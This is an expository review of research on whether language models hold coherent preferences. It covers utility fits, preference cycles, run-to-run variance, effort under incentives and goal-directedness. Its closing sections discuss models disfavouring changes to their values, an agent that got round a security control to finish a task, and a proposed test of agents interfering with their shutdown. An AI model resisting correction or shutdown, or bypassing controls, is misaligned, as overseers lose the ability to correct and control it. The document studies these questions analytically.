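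These tests measure how closely a model's preferences satisfy the axioms over a list of outcomes that the researchers wrote. Cycles are fairly easy to avoid on this list, because even a model that ranks outcomes only roughly, with disasters at the bottom and large gifts near the top, will order most sets of three consistently. Consistency is harder when the outcomes are nearly equal in value.

In one respect, the more capable models were further from the ideal used in this report. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 immediately or a different sum after a delay of up to five years. As models became more capable, a constant discount factor fit their choices less well and a hyperbolic curve fit them better. A hyperbolic discounter might value a reward after n months at 1/(1 + 0.1n) of its face value. It would then prefer $100 now to $150 in six months, which it values at about $94.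 But it would also prefer $150 in 18 months to $100 in 12 months, because it values these at about $54 and $45. A year later, when the $100 is available immediately, it will reverse this second choice. People tend to discount in this way too.

The order of the options sometimes determined the answer when the choice was close. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was labelled "A". It always took the money at $10,000 and always took the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model which always answers "A" is expressing indifference, and averaging over the two orders made the utility function fit better. But if GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,001, it would have a preferential gap instead, like the person choosing between the egg and the album.

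### Changing the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, retested the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so this is not an exact replication.

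Valuing all lives equally is coherent, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o lacks a utility function. But it does cast doubt on the utility function inferred from its forced choices. A model that has to choose between things it values equally may follow a consistent habit, which will look like a preference.

Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and changed only the order of the options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between people's answers in different countries. *Utility Engineering* had reported that the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version stayed much the same across seven languages, different labels and deliberate typing errors. These findings are compatible, because a ranking of hundreds of very different outcomes can stay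 much the same overall while the answers to close questions flip.

A single utility function fits models' preferences less well when the options are similar. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) lists of 50 similar items. The models compared jokes, cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings. When asked whom to sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B chose in a cycle, picking a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

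Chawla and colleagues tested the models for strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if a model picks the first item over the second 70 per cent of the time, and the second over the third 80 per cent of the time, it should pick the first over the third at least 80 per cent of the time. Choices based on a single ranking must satisfy this condition if the noise is of the same kind for every item. In nearly all cases, the models violated it by more than would be expected by chance, and they still did so when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

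This doesn't quite refute the kind of model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, in which some outcomes can be noisier than others. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3 for the first and 0.1 for the others. The second then beats the third almost every time, but the first beats the third only 75 per cent of the time, which breaks the condition. However, no choice of variances can produce a cycle in which each item usually beats the next, like the one with the athlete. The test also detects only whether choices depart from a single ranking, so with enough data even a small departure can be statistically significant.

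Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers combine several coherent rankings, just as a board's majority votes can form a cycle although each member is consistent. Their method estimates an effective number of rankings, which is 2 for two equally common rankings and about 1.4 when one accounts for 90 per cent of the answers. On the moral dilemmas, the estimate was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 for human respondents and 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B. The 4.9 is uncertain because the method became less reliable with five rankings in trials on artificial data. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers on three of the four tasks, but its answers about jokes required about three. One ranking was also enough for the much smaller Gemma 3 12B on three tasks, so the estimates don't show a simple decline towards one as models get larger.

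Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, used amounts of money, which must satisfy stricter conditions than rankings. They gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked what that user would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $300 for a room listed at $250, and up to $360 for one listed at $280. The second room is then the better bargain by $30, so the model should also answer $30 when asked directly how much that room's price could rise before the user no longer cared which room to take. Ford and colleagues found large disagreements between the two methods, even after averaging many answers. These judgements are a model's estimates of somebody else's preferences, so they don't show that its own preferences are incoherent. But a developer who builds an agent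 to maximise a utility function inferred from such answers would get a different agent depending on which method they used.

### Variation between runs

The disagreements that Ford and colleagues found are not due to chance, so averaging can't remove them. A model that gave the same contradictory prices every time would be perfectly consistent from run to run, but its preferences would be incoherent. Conversely, a chess program that picks at random between equally good moves plays a different game each time, yet always maximises its chance of winning.

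Both things go by the name of coherence in the literature. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the variation between runs. They split a model's error on a task into a systematic part and a random part,

error = bias² + variance

and define "error-incoherence" as the variance divided by the error. Suppose a program passes a test with probability p, and we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Its average squared distance from a pass is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is simply p. It is 0.9 for a program that passes nine times in ten and zero for one that always fails. A high value says that the errors are erratic, which is compatible with there being very few of them.

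The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that led the models to reason for longer or take more actions. Because such questions also tend to be harder, Hägele and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more erratic but about equally accurate. Length itself may not be the cause, since a model may reason for longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

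Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions but equally or more erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to approach it consistently.

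Hägele and colleagues infer from this that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The measurements support only part of that inference, because nearly all the tasks had a known right answer, which the researchers believe the models were trained to give. A network with a different lasting goal might have no reason to answer a chemistry question wrongly. The researchers also warn that if developers train towards the wrong objective, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve.

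Its explanation also relies partly on a counting argument. Systems that optimise a fixed quantity make up a share of zero among all systems that change over time according to some rule, so we shouldn't expect a trained network to be one without considerable effort. Thorstad's objection to counting goals applies here too, since developers do put considerable effort into making their models achieve things.

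Engineers can also reduce variation. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. Averaging helps least where mistakes are irreversible, because an agent that has deleted a file can't average over other attempts.

### From stated preferences to effort

People usually work harder for outcomes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utility functions predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing, so the earlier finding replicates.

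They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract or a report on a technical failure, or to translate a text from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. One version named an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and another version named one from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models compared the results without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman ran the same comparison with other changes to the prompt:

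| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and a highly ranked outcome made no difference compared with no outcome at all. Urging the models improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so they could do better work but didn't do it for the outcomes they had said they preferred.

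The models did worse work when the outcome was harmful, which should not have happened if they didn't believe in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. An agent that maximised one utility function in every context would try less hard for bad outcomes and harder for good ones. The models only tried less hard for bad ones, which looks more like a learned aversion triggered by certain words.

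Other studies do find that stated preferences predict behaviour to some extent. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted what they advised people to donate to and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The 60 per cent result in *Utility Engineering* is about stated preferences, because the models only said which painting they would save.

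Models perform better when exhorted, which suggests that they had not been using all of their ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model as goal-directed to the extent that it uses its abilities towards the goal it has been given. Suppose a model can find every error in a text when asked to proofread, but submits a draft with ten errors when told to write an error-free report. The draft is good evidence that the model did not fully use its ability to find errors, though it is a poor measure of that ability. The paper tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks that require combining several abilities, and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

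A higher score on a difficult task doesn't necessarily mean that a system is closer to ideal. The score depends on both what the system can do and how consistently it uses its abilities, and it can rise because of the first alone. Because the researcher supplies the goal, the definition also avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised about inferring goals from behaviour, but it can't show whether a model has a goal of its own.

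### Explaining instrumental behaviour

Some of these experiments tested for the instrumental behaviour that theorists expect from ideal agents. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 short scenarios, each with two possible starting points and two possible endings. In one, for example, working hard makes a promotion more likely. Larger models came closer to valuing the starting points as an agent would if it cared only about the endings. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. A planner that knows how promotions usually come about would produce this result, but so would a model that had simply learned from its training text that people think well of hard work.

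Mazeika and colleagues also asked about futures in which the model's own preference between two outcomes had been reversed. Larger models disfavoured severe reversals more strongly. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would also disfavour them, because it judges its future self by its present utility function. A simpler explanation may be that the description says the model has come to prefer something it rates badly, and the bad rating carries over to the whole description. Mazeika and colleagues say that their results do not show present models resisting changes to their values. Given what Zhou and Ackerman found, a model's stated dislike of being changed is weak evidence that it would act to prevent the change.

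More capable models assigned lower utility to outcomes in which an AI holds coercive power over others, while the utility they assigned to other kinds of power did not change with capability. This is mildly reassuring about the models' stated preferences, but it doesn't test whether they would seek power as a means to something else.

A language model acting as an agent can behave instrumentally without a utility function over all outcomes. It needs only a goal for the task, which the user supplies, and some ability to work out the steps. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent on such tasks. The agent coped well with intermediate goals and with changes to the setting that left the difficulty the same. But irrelevant features that looked like goals also affected it, whereas an ideal agent would have ignored them.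 The paper also tested whether information about the goal could be read from the network's internal activity. As with the world models of Richens and colleagues, finding such information doesn't establish how the agent uses it.

A similar explanation could apply to an agent that got round a security control to finish a task. Training rewarded the agent for finishing tasks, the control was in the way, and the agent could see how to remove it. Turner and Tadepalli's argument about retargetable training doesn't assume an ideal agent either. A simple cause wouldn't make the harm any smaller, so a developer can't dismiss such an incident on the grounds that the system is far from a perfect maximiser. But the incident doesn't show that the system has a lasting goal that it would protect from retraining.

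Experiments can partly distinguish these explanations, because a maximiser's behaviour should depend on how much it stands to gain. Suppose an agent earns one point for every file it processes, and someone will switch it off unless it gives up ten points to prevent this. A maximiser would give up the points if it had 500 files left, but not if it had five. An agent that has only learned to clear obstacles would interfere with the shutdown about equally often in both cases, and might stop interfering if the instructions described the switch in different words.
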